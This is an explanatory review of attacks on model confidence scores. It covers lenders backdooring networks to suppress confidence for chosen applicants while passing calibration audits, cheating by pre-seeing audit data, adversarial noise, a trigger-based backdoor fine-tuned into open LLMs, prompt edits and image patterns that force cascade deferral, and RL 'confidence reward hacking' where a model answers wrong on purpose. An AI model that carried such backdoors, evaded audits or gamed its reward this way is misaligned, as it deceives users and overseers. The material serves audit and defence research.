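Dividing both sides of the test by $n_b$ shows that it limits the size of the gap in each bin to $\alpha$. (A comment beside this step in Rabanser's thesis puts the absolute value inside the sum, which would be a different test that many well-calibrated models would fail.) If every bin passes, expected calibration error (ECE) can't exceed $\alpha$. But ECE can stay below $\alpha$ even when a bin fails, because a large gap in a small bin barely changes it, so testing each bin is stricter.

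The proofs in steps 2 to 4 are zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement about hidden values is true without revealing the values. In this protocol, the lender holds each hidden number $x$ together with a tag $M$, while the auditor holds a key $K$ for that number and a global key $\Delta$. They satisfy

$$M = K + \Delta x$$

in arithmetic over a large finite field. To pass off a different number $x'$, the lender would need the tag $M + \Delta(x' - x)$, which it can't compute without knowing $\Delta$. Tags also add up: $M_1 + M_2$ is a valid tag for $x_1 + x_2$ under the key $K_1 + K_2$. The two sides can therefore total up hidden scores cheaply, and a calibration test consists mostly of totals.

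The audit needs both the proof and the calibration test. Without the proof, the lender could show the auditor honest-looking scores that its model never produced. But the proof shows only that the lender ran its network correctly, and the network itself can be built to lower confidence for chosen applicants. The paper proves this by construction. Anyone can modify a feed-forward network by adding neurons that detect whether chosen features lie in chosen ranges and, if so, add fixed amounts to the raw class scores. Inputs outside those ranges get exactly the same output as before.

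### What a threshold of 0.10 decides

Here are the calibration results for the same five models, with a flag threshold of 0.10 applied to the bin that contains the target score:

| Dataset | ε | ECE before | ECE after | Gap in targeted bin | Result at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.15 | 0.0327 | 0.0910 | 0.3721 | flagged |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.15 | 0.0662 | 0.1821 | 0.5845 | flagged |
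| UTKFace | 0.15 | 0.0671 | 0.1728 | 0.3287 | flagged |
| Credit | 0.20 | 0.0094 | 0.0292 | 0.1135 | flagged |
| Adult | 0.10 | 0.0109 | 0.0234 | 0.0916 | passes |

The Adult model passes even though its target score of 0.55 is lower than Credit's 0.60. One reason is that the model was less accurate for the targeted group to begin with. It classifies about 76% of them correctly, so a score of 0.55 is only about 0.21 too low.

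The other reason is that the targeted applicants share bins with people for whom the model's low confidence is genuine, which dilutes the measured gap. The gap for the targeted applicants alone should be about 0.34 on Credit and 0.21 on Adult, but the measured gaps are less than half of that. If the other people's scores are well calibrated, the targeted applicants make up roughly 34% of the bin on Credit and 43% on Adult.

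An audit on a new sample could easily clear the Credit model or flag the Adult one. The Credit reference set has 9,000 cases, about 194 of them in the target group, so the bin holds roughly 580 people. A similar calculation gives about 1,900 for Adult. The standard errors are then about 0.02 for Credit and 0.01 for Adult, and both gaps lie within one standard error of the 0.10 threshold.

An auditor who suspected the right group could do much better by testing it alone. Among the roughly 820 targeted people in the Adult reference set, a gap of 0.21 would be unmistakable. But the group is hard to guess. Those targeted in the paper's extra experiments include loans above $20,000, loans with interest below 6%, and husbands with more than 13 years of education. The owner doesn't need a rule to define the group, since Mirage can also learn it from examples, which would leave the auditor with no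 obvious group to test.

The CIFAR-100 result probably makes detection look easier than it is. Only 100 of the 10,000 test photos show willows. Changing one photo's score moves it from one bin to another and shifts each bin's total by at most 1, so changing 100 scores can raise ECE by at most 200/10,000 = 0.02. The reported rise is 0.116, so most of it must come from untargeted photos, which suggests that the fine-tuning disturbed scores well beyond the willows. The paper does report some spillover, with slight underconfidence remaining even after the authors removed every targeted case from the reference data. A more careful owner would try to avoid this spillover, and the smaller rise in ECE would be harder to detect.

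### Honest models that fail

Like any check against labelled answers, this audit can't distinguish manipulation from honest miscalibration. To leave room for honest error, *Confidential Guardian* suggests that an auditor might allow an ECE between 0.01 and 0.03. A limit of 0.03 flags the honest Gaussian, CIFAR-100 and UTKFace models and passes the manipulated Credit and Adult models, so it makes an error on all five datasets. A limit of 0.02 would separate the honest and manipulated models on Credit and Adult but would still flag the other three honest models.

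So the auditor has to choose a threshold that suits the kind of model. The paper recommends running a baseline study on representative data and adjusting for rare classes, the stakes and any industry rules. This is sensible, though it gives a lender an incentive to argue that its data are unusually hard to classify.

It is harder to judge whether a limit of 0.10 per bin would wrongly flag honest models, because the paper gives numerical gaps only for the targeted bin. A model's largest bin gap is always at least as large as its ECE, so a limit of 0.05 would certainly flag the honest CIFAR-100 and UTKFace models. The test also has no minimum bin size, so a model can fail the whole audit because of one answer that is alone in its bin. An auditor would need to merge such bins or allow for sampling error in each one.

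For these reasons, the paper treats a failed audit as grounds for investigation rather than proof of manipulation. Even deliberate suppression can be meant to protect people. In *Inducing Uncertainty on Open-Weight Models for Test-Time Privacy in Image Recognition*, Ashiq, Triantafillou and colleagues make a model as uncertain as possible about protected instances, so that nobody can use its predictions from incorrect personal data to harm people. The model's accuracy on other instances stays high, as with Mirage. An auditor who finds unusually low confidence in one group of cases still has to ask who benefits from it.

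### Weaker and cruder attacks

The owner can make the attack weaker by raising $\varepsilon$. With two classes, $\varepsilon = 0.50$ gives a target score of 0.75 and $\varepsilon = 0.80$ gives 0.90. The gap in the targeted bin shrinks accordingly:

| Dataset | ε = 0 | ε = 0.10–0.20 | ε = 0.50 | ε = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.034 | 0.372 | 0.224 | 0.107 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.069 | 0.585 | 0.157 | 0.122 |
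| UTKFace | 0.067 | 0.329 | 0.215 | 0.091 |
| Credit | 0.025 | 0.114 | 0.073 | 0.042 |
| Adult | 0.024 | 0.092 | 0.063 | 0.049 |
| Flagged at 0.10 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

*Confidential Guardian* argues that the attacks hardest to detect are also the least useful, because the targeted scores start to mix with everyone else's. On UTKFace, the overlap between the two score distributions (1 means identical) rises from 0.11 at $\varepsilon = 0.15$ to 0.91 at $\varepsilon = 0.80$, where a threshold could hardly separate the targeted people from the rest.

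The argument is weaker for the lender. On Credit, the overlap at $\varepsilon = 0.50$ is only 0.28. A decision threshold of 0.80 would still send most people with scores near 0.75 to manual review, and a flag threshold of 0.10 would miss the gap of 0.073. The lender would also have to inconvenience some other applicants, but it might accept this, and doing so would make the policy look less selective.

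The cruder attack in the first column worries me more than the weaker ones. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the target is the same for every label, so the model can no longer distinguish the correct label from the others within the group. Its accuracy on the group falls from 94% to 51% on Credit and from 92% to 6% on willows. But its confidence is just as low, so it is close to calibrated, and all five models pass a calibration audit at 0.10.

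The paper sets this version aside because an accuracy audit can easily catch it, which is true if the auditor checks the right group. Overall accuracy on Credit falls only from 91.71% to 90.96%, and an auditor without the original model for comparison would have little reason to question the lower figure. A lender that never intends to serve these applicants also has no use for accurate labels on them. An auditor checking calibration therefore also needs to check accuracy by group, and preferably compare it with another competent model's accuracy on the same people.

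### Who chooses the reference data

The audit can find a gap only where it has data. An empty bin passes automatically, because both sides of the test are zero. In experiments, detection got worse on every dataset as more of the target group was removed from the reference set.

On the estimates above for Credit, leaving out only about 33 of the 194 targeted applicants would reduce the gap in the bin to 0.10, and leaving out half would reduce it to about 0.07. A lender that supplies the reference data itself could leave out targeted applicants by accident. The protocol allows a lender to supply hidden reference data, which takes fewer resources, but then the auditor has to trust that the data are representative.

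Loans are also hard to audit because nobody knows whether an applicant would have repaid a loan the lender never made. If the lender has been putting off a group for years, it will have few repayment records for that group, and the auditor may need records from other lenders.

Public reference data have a different weakness. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares two authors with *Confidential Guardian*, shows how an owner can cheat if it sees the audit data before committing to a model. In the main example, the owner puts the audit cases into the training data with correct labels and surrounds each one with near-copies that have wrong labels. A decision tree trained honestly on those data was over 99% accurate on the audit set and under 30% accurate on fresh data from the same source. Every cryptographic proof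 would still pass, because the proofs cover only the audit set. Six of the nine published certification schemes examined in the paper were at least partly vulnerable.

Those experiments covered accuracy, fairness and privacy, but the same logic applies to calibration. A lender that knows the reference set could train its model to give normal confidence scores to the applicants in it and low scores to everyone else like them. *Confidential Guardian* lists the reference set as public and notes that an auditor may have to spend more to gather data the lender hasn't seen. The later work suggests this expense is essential.

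As a remedy, the owner commits to its model before the auditor draws fresh data at random, and produces its proof only afterwards. For an accuracy audit with $n$ cases and a margin of $\delta$, Luck and colleagues bound the chance of each kind of wrong verdict by $2e^{-2n\delta^2}$. With 10,000 cases and a margin of 0.02, this bound is below 0.001, and a model that passes has a true error rate at most 0.04 above the target. A calibration audit would need similar guarantees for each bin. Even with a looser margin of 0.05, the same bound requires 1,600 cases per bin, and sparse bins rarely have that many. The auditor also can't reuse the data once the owner has seen them.

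Auditors can also keep checking a model after deployment. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) presents a zero-knowledge protocol that checks fairness between groups on the queries clients send, and that the owner answers the vast majority of them with the committed model. Calibration is harder to monitor this way because the right answers arrive late or never. But an auditor could count how often each group gets an "uncertain" result without needing labels. A large difference wouldn't prove manipulation, but it would help the auditor decide where to collect labels.

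### What the proofs cost

The cryptography is practical for small models. On an ordinary laptop simulating both parties, a proof took 0.033 seconds per reference case for the Gaussian model, 0.42 seconds for Credit and 0.73 seconds for Adult. The whole Credit audit would take about an hour and require exchanging 25 gigabytes of data. Changing the flag threshold doesn't change the time or data required.

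For image models, however, the paper estimates 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per face for UTKFace, or 18 days and 6 terabytes for its 4,741 reference cases. It gives the same figures as upper limits for CIFAR-100. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a round-up of figures published by August 2026, quotes 150 seconds per token on one processor core for Llama-3 8B, an open language model. At that speed, 10,000 one-token answers would take 17 days. An auditor could split the work between machines or use fewer cases, but fewer cases would make the bins noisier.

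A proof of how the lender *trained* the model would be a stronger safeguard. Rabanser proposes this as a long-term goal, since a proof that covers the loss function would rule out Mirage's extra term. In 2025 such proofs were practical only for simple models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) offers one for language models, and the proof fails if the trainer changes the declared objective.

A proof of training still wouldn't stop a lender that tampers with its data. Suppose the lender uses ordinary cross-entropy but flips the labels on 40% of the training records that resemble the targeted applicants. For a score of $p$ on the true label, the average loss is

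$$-0.6\ln p - 0.4\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.60$, exactly the score that Mirage aims for. *Confidential Guardian* mentions this route and notes that it is harder to tune and may cost some accuracy. A calibration audit on fresh, correctly labelled data could still detect it, because the audit measures the scores and doesn't depend on how the lender produced them.

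## Outsiders who change a model's confidence through fine-tuning or altered input

Unlike the lender, an outsider may have access only to a copy of a model that someone else will later install, or only to the picture or text given to the model. Two results from 2024 showed that either kind of access can be enough to change the model's confidence.

### Image noise that moves the score and keeps the label

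Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, added noise to images to change a classifier's confidence without changing its label. Their search tries a small change to the image, keeps it if the score moves in the right direction and the label stays the same, and then tries another. One version uses the classifier's internal gradients. The other needs only the probabilities that the classifier returns, and these are its results for two kinds of network, a ResNet and a Vision Transformer (ViT):

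| Model and images | Accuracy | Confidence before | Suppressed | Inflated | ECE before | ECE suppressed | ECE inflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 photos | 0.881 | 0.916 | 0.465 | 0.996 | 0.052 | 0.540 | 0.124 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 photos | 0.935 | 0.882 | 0.404 | 0.974 | 0.064 | 0.572 | 0.043 |
| ResNet, traffic signs | 0.972 | 0.980 | 0.591 | 0.998 | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.029 |
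| ViT, traffic signs | 0.947 | 0.922 | 0.498 | 0.976 | 0.040 | 0.459 | 0.029 |

Suppression raises expected calibration error (ECE) far more than inflation does because these classifiers are accurate. Even if inflation pushed every score to 1, the gap between confidence and accuracy for the first ResNet would be only 1 − 0.881 = 0.119. Inflation lowers the ECE of both ViT models, which were underconfident before the attack, so their attacked scores would do better in a calibration audit than their original scores.

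Inflated confidence can do harm even when ECE is low. The first ResNet's mean score is 0.996, so at least 96% of its scores must be 0.90 or higher. A decision threshold of 0.90 would therefore let through at least two thirds of its wrong labels, including many that a person would otherwise have checked.

An attacker who knows the right answers can do worse by inflating the wrong labels and suppressing the right ones. For accuracy $q$ and $K$ classes, a perfect attack of this kind would leave the right labels with scores of $1/K$ and the wrong ones with scores of 1, so the ECE would be

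$$q\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right) + (1-q) = 1-\frac{q}{K}$$

For the first ResNet and 100 classes, that is 0.99. The measured value was 0.606, partly because the search stopped after a limited number of steps. A perfect version would also reduce AUROC to zero, because every wrong label would rank above every right one.

Tools for detecting adversarial images (images altered to fool a model) were less reliable against attacks on confidence than against attacks that changed the label. On the first ResNet, three detectors had AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00 when the same search method changed the label, but 0.54 to 0.90 when it suppressed confidence and 0.52 to 0.78 when it inflated confidence.

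Hiding the probabilities from users would stop an attacker from searching for noise directly on the target model, but the attacker could build the noise on a different model. Noise that Obadinma and colleagues built on the ViT lowered the ResNet's mean confidence from 0.916 to between 0.73 and 0.78. This method gives the attacker less control, because the search does not prevent the target model's label from changing.

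Ordinary recalibration didn't help. The first ResNet's ECE under the combined attack was 0.643 with temperature scaling. Training on adversarial images reduced it to 0.431 but cut accuracy from 0.881 to 0.790. The model's lowest ECE, 0.218, came from compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues designed to move low scores into a higher, narrower range.

Compression scaling looks less useful for a system that escalates doubtful cases, because it raises accurate low scores along with suppressed ones. In the steel factory, some images that need inspection would then clear the 0.90 threshold. The factory could raise the threshold, but this would also send images with suppressed scores back to the inspector.

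### A hidden trigger in a fine-tuned language model

For the other 2024 result, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (*Uncertainty is Fragile*) used fine-tuning to give four open language models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. They trained each model on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half of them with the trigger. On the questions with the trigger, the training pushed the probabilities of the answer options towards being equal. It also rewarded the model for keeping its original answer.

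Each question had six options, so a fully successful attack leaves the top choice with a probability just above 1/6 (about 0.17), which is below almost any decision threshold.

The attack succeeded on 100% of test questions for Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and on 97.2% for Yi-34B. Zeng and colleagues measured uncertainty in two ways, by the spread of the probabilities and by the number of options needed to include the right answer with a set reliability, and reported the lower of the two success rates. A success means only that the trigger made the model more uncertain, so it could be a modest fall in confidence that crosses no decision threshold.

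The backdoor mostly kept working when the prompt or the type of question changed. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the rate fell to 76.8% for Mistral but stayed at 100% for the other three models. On medical exam questions, which the fine-tuning data didn't include, the rate was 57.2% for Mistral and stayed high for the others.

A calibration audit is much less likely to catch this attack than to catch the lender's. Mirage picks out people by their features, so an auditor with enough records of those people can measure the gap. Zeng and colleagues' backdoor responds to a trigger that ordinary test questions don't contain, and the model behaves normally without it. An auditor could test 10,000 clean questions and find nothing. (A backdoor can also push the other way, as in the models discussed later that report high belief in false answers.)

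The attack leaves the answer unchanged only if the system always takes the most probable option. Many language models choose their answers at random according to the probabilities. If six options have nearly equal probabilities, the model would pick the original answer only about one time in six, so users would see wrong answers as well as low confidence. That would make the backdoor more harmful but also easier to notice.

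### Why suppression can change the label

Inflation moves a prediction away from the point where the label changes, while suppression moves it closer. Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.50, 0.42 and 0.08. Shifting 0.05 from the first class to the second produces 0.45 and 0.47, which changes the label. The opposite shift produces 0.55 and 0.37, and the attacker can keep raising the first probability towards 1 without changing the label.

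This matters most when the attacker can't make small adjustments. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies graph neural networks, which classify items by their links to other items. In a bank's fraud detector, the items might be accounts and the links transactions. A fraudster can add a transaction but not a fraction of one, and a single new transaction may shift the probabilities enough to change an account's label.

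Dang and colleagues adapted the image attack to graphs. Inflation raised scores close to 1, but suppression succeeded in only 76 of 100 attempts. It failed mostly on predictions with confidence near 0.55, where the second-highest score was often close to the highest.

Part of the problem was that the older attack aimed to shrink the difference between the top two probabilities. In the three-class example, that difference reaches zero when both are 0.46, but the top class's score could fall to just above 0.33 if all three classes were nearly equal. Dang and colleagues therefore aimed for equal probabilities across all classes, avoided links that were likely to flip the label, and compared several sequences of changes instead of always taking the best next step. Their version succeeded in all 100 attempts and lowered confidence by an average of 0.364, compared with 0.285 for the adapted attack.

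Random changes to a target's links also left the label unchanged in all 100 attempts and lowered confidence by 0.237 on average. An attacker can therefore cause much of the drop without skill or knowledge of the model. The stronger attack assumes full access to the model's gradients, which a real fraudster probably wouldn't have.

The calibration method made a large difference on graphs. After the strongest suppression attack on Cora, a network of linked research papers, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.089 with temperature scaling and 0.028 with a method that gives more weight to the graph's most informative links. On PubMed, another such network, the figures were 0.135 and 0.065.

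Image classifiers show the opposite pattern for small changes. Obadinma and colleagues took CIFAR-100 photos on which the ResNet's confidence was about 0.90 and tried to move it by 0.10. Lowering it took 8.5 queries on average, and raising it took 36.5. When confidence started at 0.80, lowering it took 6.5 queries and raising it took 9.8.

The shape of the softmax function probably explains much of this. Changing the raw class scores shifts the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and a given shift moves the probability less when the probability is closer to 1. Lowering the probability from 0.90 to 0.80 changes the log-odds by 0.81, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 changes them by 2.40, about three times as much. Starting from 0.80, lowering it to 0.70 changes the log-odds by 0.54 and raising it to 0.90 changes them by 0.81, a ratio of 1.5, which matches the ratio of the query counts.

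Inflating a model's confidence is less likely to change the predicted label, so it is safer for an attacker who can make only coarse changes or wants the most extreme score possible. Suppressing confidence takes less effort when the attacker can make fine adjustments and needs only a small change in the score. Many real attackers would need only a small change. For example, if a system sends predictions with confidence below 0.90 to a human, an attacker can divert a 0.97 prediction by lowering its score to 0.89. No other class can then score above 0.11, so the predicted label stays the same.

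### Rewording a question to lower stated confidence

The attacks described so far change computed confidence. An attacker can also try to change stated confidence by altering the words of the prompt. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, did this with synonyms, typos and small word edits meant to preserve the meaning. They also searched for strings of extra words that lower confidence across many questions. These attacks do not require access to the model's probabilities.

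The largest fall in average confidence was 30%, but typical falls were much smaller. Across two models, three question sets and four ways of asking for confidence, substituting synonyms lowered the average by 5.8 percentage points, and swapping, removing and replacing random words lowered it by 7.6 points. Synonyms reduced confidence on 29% of questions and random word edits on 42%, by about 18 points in both cases.

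The effect depended heavily on how the prompt asked for confidence. On yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, GPT-3.5 stated an average confidence of 96.3% when asked for just an answer and a number, and synonyms lowered this only to 95.6%. When the prompt asked for a confidence score at each step and then an overall one, synonyms lowered the average from 85.2% to 71.1%. Scores in the first format changed less, but they are of little use to a threshold even without an attack because they bunch near 95%.

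The answers often changed too, which makes these results harder to interpret than the image results. Swapping in synonyms changed 22% of the answers that had been right, and random word edits changed 42%. Confidence should fall when an edit turns a right answer into a wrong one, so the average fall mixes real suppression with appropriate drops in confidence.

Some of the drop in confidence may also come from how the attacker searches for edits. One of the four formats averages confidence over several randomly sampled answers, so the score varies a little even when the question stays the same. An attacker who tries many edits and keeps the lowest score will therefore find some decrease by chance. This may be why random word edits lowered Llama-3-8B's confidence on 67% of questions from TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions) in the sampled format, but on 22% when the model gave a single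 step-by-step answer without random sampling.

Obadinma and Zhu found that most of the defences they tried didn't work or made matters worse. They mainly tested GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3-8B, with further checks on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. All four models date from mid-2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well handle typos and synonyms better. The result is therefore good evidence that stated confidence can depend on irrelevant wording, but weak evidence about how much it does in the models companies use now.

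### Forcing a cascade to use its expensive model

A cascade passes a question from a weak, cheap model to a strong, expensive one when the weak model's confidence is low. A user who pays the same price either way has a reason to lower that confidence, because the user gets the strong model's answer while the provider pays for the extra computation.

*FORCED DEFERRAL* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack on cascades that answer multiple-choice questions about images. The attacker adds a learned pattern around the edge of the picture that makes the weak model's token probabilities less concentrated. The attacker leaves the middle of the picture readable so that the strong model can still answer correctly. To design the pattern, the attacker needs the weak model's probabilities, or those of a related model, but doesn't need to know the provider's threshold or which confidence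 score it uses. The same pattern works on new images.

The paper tests weak and strong models from two open families, Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL. On a benchmark called MMBench, one measure of the weak Gemma model's mean confidence fell from 0.87 to 0.51. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, all three confidence scores fell for both weak models:

| Confidence score | Gemma, clean → altered | Qwen, clean → altered |
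|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer token | 0.87 → 0.04 | 0.73 → 0.09 |
| Geometric mean over the whole response | 0.86 → 0.49 | 0.80 → 0.59 |
| Word overlap between repeated responses | 0.55 → 0.30 | 0.48 → 0.24 |

Switching to a different confidence score would not protect the provider. Even agreement between repeated responses, which the attacker did not target directly, fell by about half.

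Close to 100% of altered questions reached the strong model on all three benchmarks for most threshold settings, even when the provider had set the threshold to escalate only a small share of clean questions. Blurring the image hardly changed the escalation rate, and adding text that encouraged the model to doubt its answer raised it only moderately.

The attacker also got better answers. With a threshold that escalated 10% of clean questions, the accuracy of the whole cascade changed as follows:

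| Benchmark | Test questions | Gemma, clean → altered | Qwen, clean → altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 117 | 0.744 → 0.897 | 0.802 → 0.889 |
| MMMU | 910 | 0.402 → 0.551 | 0.420 → 0.597 |
| ScienceQA | 2,017 | 0.748 → 0.873 | 0.884 → 0.949 |

The MMBench gain for Gemma is only 18 questions, but the gains on the larger benchmarks are too big to be noise. When the strong model came from the other family, the altered images still beat the clean cascade in five of the six combinations. The paper's text reports an improvement in all six, but in its table Qwen's accuracy on ScienceQA falls from 0.884 to 0.876.

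Liu and colleagues tested three simple ways of cleaning the images before they reach the weak model. Reducing the number of colours had little effect. Random noise weakened the attack only when the threshold escalated few clean questions. JPEG compression worked best but didn't bring the escalation rate back to normal. These tests probably overstate how well the defences work, since an attacker who expected compression could design a pattern to survive it.

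Cropping the edge of every image would remove this pattern, though it might also remove content from unaltered images. But a version of the attack that spread the alteration over the whole image still raised the Gemma cascade's accuracy on MMBench from 0.744 to 0.863.

The size of the drop could help a provider more than image cleaning does. With four options, the most probable letter must have at least a quarter of the probability that goes to letters. An average of 0.04 therefore means that most of the probability has moved to tokens that aren't answer letters. Questions that haven't been tampered with should rarely cause this, so a check could flag any answer-token score far below 0.25. An attacker could respond with a milder pattern that puts scores just under the decision threshold, but would need to know roughly where the threshold is.

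### Attacks that make a cascade give wrong answers

An attacker who wants to harm a cascade's users can do the opposite and keep difficult questions from reaching the strong model. Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, studied text cascades in which a separate small language model reads the weak model's answer and decides whether to escalate. They added text to the question to mislead the weak model and the decision model together.

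Attacking only one of the two models is less effective. If only the weak model is wrong, the decision model may detect the error and escalate to the strong model, which then corrects it. If the attack misleads only the decision model, the weak model's answer may still be right. Sun and colleagues therefore alternated between the two targets, and while working on the decision model they preferred changes that preserved the weak model's errors.

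Across 33 cascades, attacks with a single aim reduced accuracy by up to 84.6% and increased token cost by up to 148.9% and running time by up to 108.9%. These are the worst cases, so the effect on a typical cascade would be smaller. The results also show that letting another model make the decision, instead of relying on the weak model's own confidence, doesn't remove the vulnerability, because the attacker can target that other model.

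Sun and colleagues also explain why a cascade can make more mistakes than its strong model would make alone. Let $s$ be the share of questions that the weak model answers without escalation, $e_w$ its error rate on those questions, and $e_s$ the error rate the strong model would have on the same questions. The strong model handles everything else in both cases, so the difference in overall error is

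$$\text{error of cascade} - \text{error of strong model alone} = s\,(e_w - e_s)$$

Suppose the weak model keeps 70% of questions and gets 6% of them wrong, while the strong model would get 4% of them wrong. The cascade then makes 0.70 × 0.02 = 1.4 percentage points more errors than the strong model alone, which may be acceptable given the savings. If altered text raises the share the weak model keeps to 90%, its error rate to 40% and the strong model's to 10%, the difference grows to 0.90 × 0.30 = 27 points.

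The argument depends on the strong model being at least as accurate as the weak model on the questions the weak model keeps. This is usually true, but a cascade can be more accurate than its strong model if the weak model is better at some kind of question and keeps those questions.

The same equation explains why accuracy rises under forced deferral. When nearly every altered question reaches the strong model, $s$ is close to zero and the cascade does about as well as the strong model alone. Suppressed confidence therefore costs the provider money, while users get less accurate answers when confidence is inflated.

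### Why a threshold set on clean data fails

A provider usually sets the threshold $\gamma$ by running the weak model on a sample of ordinary questions and choosing the score that a target share $\rho$ of them fall below:

$$P(\text{score} < \gamma \mid \text{clean question}) = \rho$$

Estimating $\gamma$ from a clean sample controls the escalation rate only for questions that resemble the sample. It does not limit the rate for altered questions, which was near 1 in Liu and colleagues' tests with the same $\gamma$. A larger clean sample would make the estimate of $\gamma$ more precise, but it would still contain no altered questions.

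Suppose the threshold escalates 10% of clean questions, every altered question goes to the strong model, and the strong model costs ten times as much per question as the weak one. The provider's costs then depend on the share of altered questions:

| Altered questions | Sent to the strong model | Cost per question (weak model = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 2.00 |
| 5% | 14.5% | 2.45 |
| 20% | 28% | 3.80 |
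| 100% | 100% | 11.00 |

If 5% of the questions are altered, costs rise by 22.5%. In the last row, the cascade costs more than the strong model alone because the provider still pays for the weak model's unused answers. The more a cascade normally saves, the more its costs can rise. Sun and colleagues cite Cascadeflow, an open-source tool with reported savings of up to 85%. If a cascade normally costs 15% as much as the strong model, forcing every question to the strong model raises costs nearly sevenfold.

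A provider could instead keep adjusting the threshold so that the strong model gets a fixed share of questions. This caps the bill but shifts the harm to honest users, because the altered questions have the lowest scores and take places that difficult honest questions would have had. If the cap is 10% of all questions, only about 5.3% of honest questions reach the strong model when 5% of all questions are altered, and none do when 10% are altered.

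On clean MMBench questions, the Gemma cascade was right 81.2% of the time when it escalated 30% of them to the strong model and 74.4% of the time when it escalated 10%. If a provider capped escalation at 30% and attackers altered 22% of all questions, every altered question would be escalated, leaving room for only about 10% of the honest ones. Honest users could then lose almost seven percentage points of accuracy.

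Tracking each account's escalation rate would probably work better than moving the threshold. If each of an honest user's questions has a 10% chance of escalation, the chance of five escalations in a row is about one in 100,000. But a user who mostly asks hard questions might have a 50% chance each time, which raises the chance of five in a row to one in 32. Even for that user, the chance of 20 in a row is about one in a million, so a provider could safely flag an account that reaches 20. An attacker can avoid the flag, however, by altering only the questions that matter most or by spreading them over many accounts.

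## A training reward that pays for wrong answers with low confidence

Training can distort confidence scores even without an attack on the model. Many language models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. The model samples several answers to a question, a grader gives each one a number called a reward, and training makes the higher-reward answers more likely. If the reward ignores stated confidence, training does not encourage the model to report doubt. A reward that includes confidence in the wrong way can be higher when the model gives up on a question it might have got right.

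### A reward that ignores confidence

The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has an expected reward of 0.10, while "I don't know" gets 0. Stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so a model can state 100% confidence in every answer without lowering its reward.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some relevant paragraphs so that the model would often lack the information it needed. The trained model was right 63.0% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that reported 100% confidence for every answer would get the same ECE and AUROC, because 1 − 0.63 = 0.37 and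 identical scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

The model was already overconfident before training. On HotpotQA, it was right only 39.7% of the time and had an ECE of 0.53, and its ECE fell as training raised its accuracy. On six other question sets, however, training made calibration worse, with ECE rising from 0.40 to 0.46 while accuracy hardly changed.

### Proper scoring rules

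A proper scoring rule grades confidence in such a way that reporting the true probability gives the best expected result. The Brier score, a common example, is the squared difference between the reported confidence $c$ and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

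The term $(c-p)^2$ is zero only when $c = p$. When $p = 0.3$, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting $c = 0.3$ and 0.57 for reporting $c = 0.9$.

The term $p(1-p)$ is the penalty that remains after an honest report. It is zero when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. Any model can produce an answer that is certain to be wrong by writing "Unknown" or gibberish. If the Brier penalty is the whole reward, doing this and reporting a confidence of 0 earns the maximum on every question.

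In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, with only the Brier penalty. Its accuracy fell below 0.1% on all four question sets.

### When a deliberate error earns more than an honest attempt

The obvious repair is to add a reward of 1 for a right answer. If the Brier penalty has weight $k$, a model that tries its best and reports its true chance of success can expect

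$$p - k\,p(1-p)$$

A deliberate error with a reported confidence of 0 earns exactly 0, whatever the weight:

| Chance of success | Honest attempt, k = 1 | Honest attempt, k = 2 | Deliberate error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0 |

At $k = 1$ the expected reward simplifies to $p^2$, so an honest attempt never does worse than giving up. At $k = 2$ it is $p(2p-1)$, which is negative for any question the model has less than a 50% chance of getting right.

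Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. Most of the attacks on confidence described so far aim to change the score without changing the answer. Here the model makes its answer wrong and then reports a low confidence score, which is perfectly accurate. A calibration audit would pass a model that did this on every question, just as it would pass the crudest version of the lender's attack. An accuracy test would catch the problem if the tester knew how accurate the model should be.

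### Three conditions for a safe reward

Write $f(c)$ for the reward for a right answer with confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ for the reward for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues require three things:

1. **Interpretability:** $f$ rises with confidence and $g$ falls.
2. **Proper scoring:** for every chance of success $p$, the expected reward $p f(c) + (1-p) g(c)$ is highest at $c = p$.
3. **Best effort:** the expected reward of a model that reports honestly rises with its chance of success.

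Brier rewards always meet the first two conditions, so the question is whether they meet the third. Let $H(p) = p f(p) + (1-p) g(p)$ be the expected reward of an honest model. Its slope is

$$H'(p) = f(p) - g(p)$$

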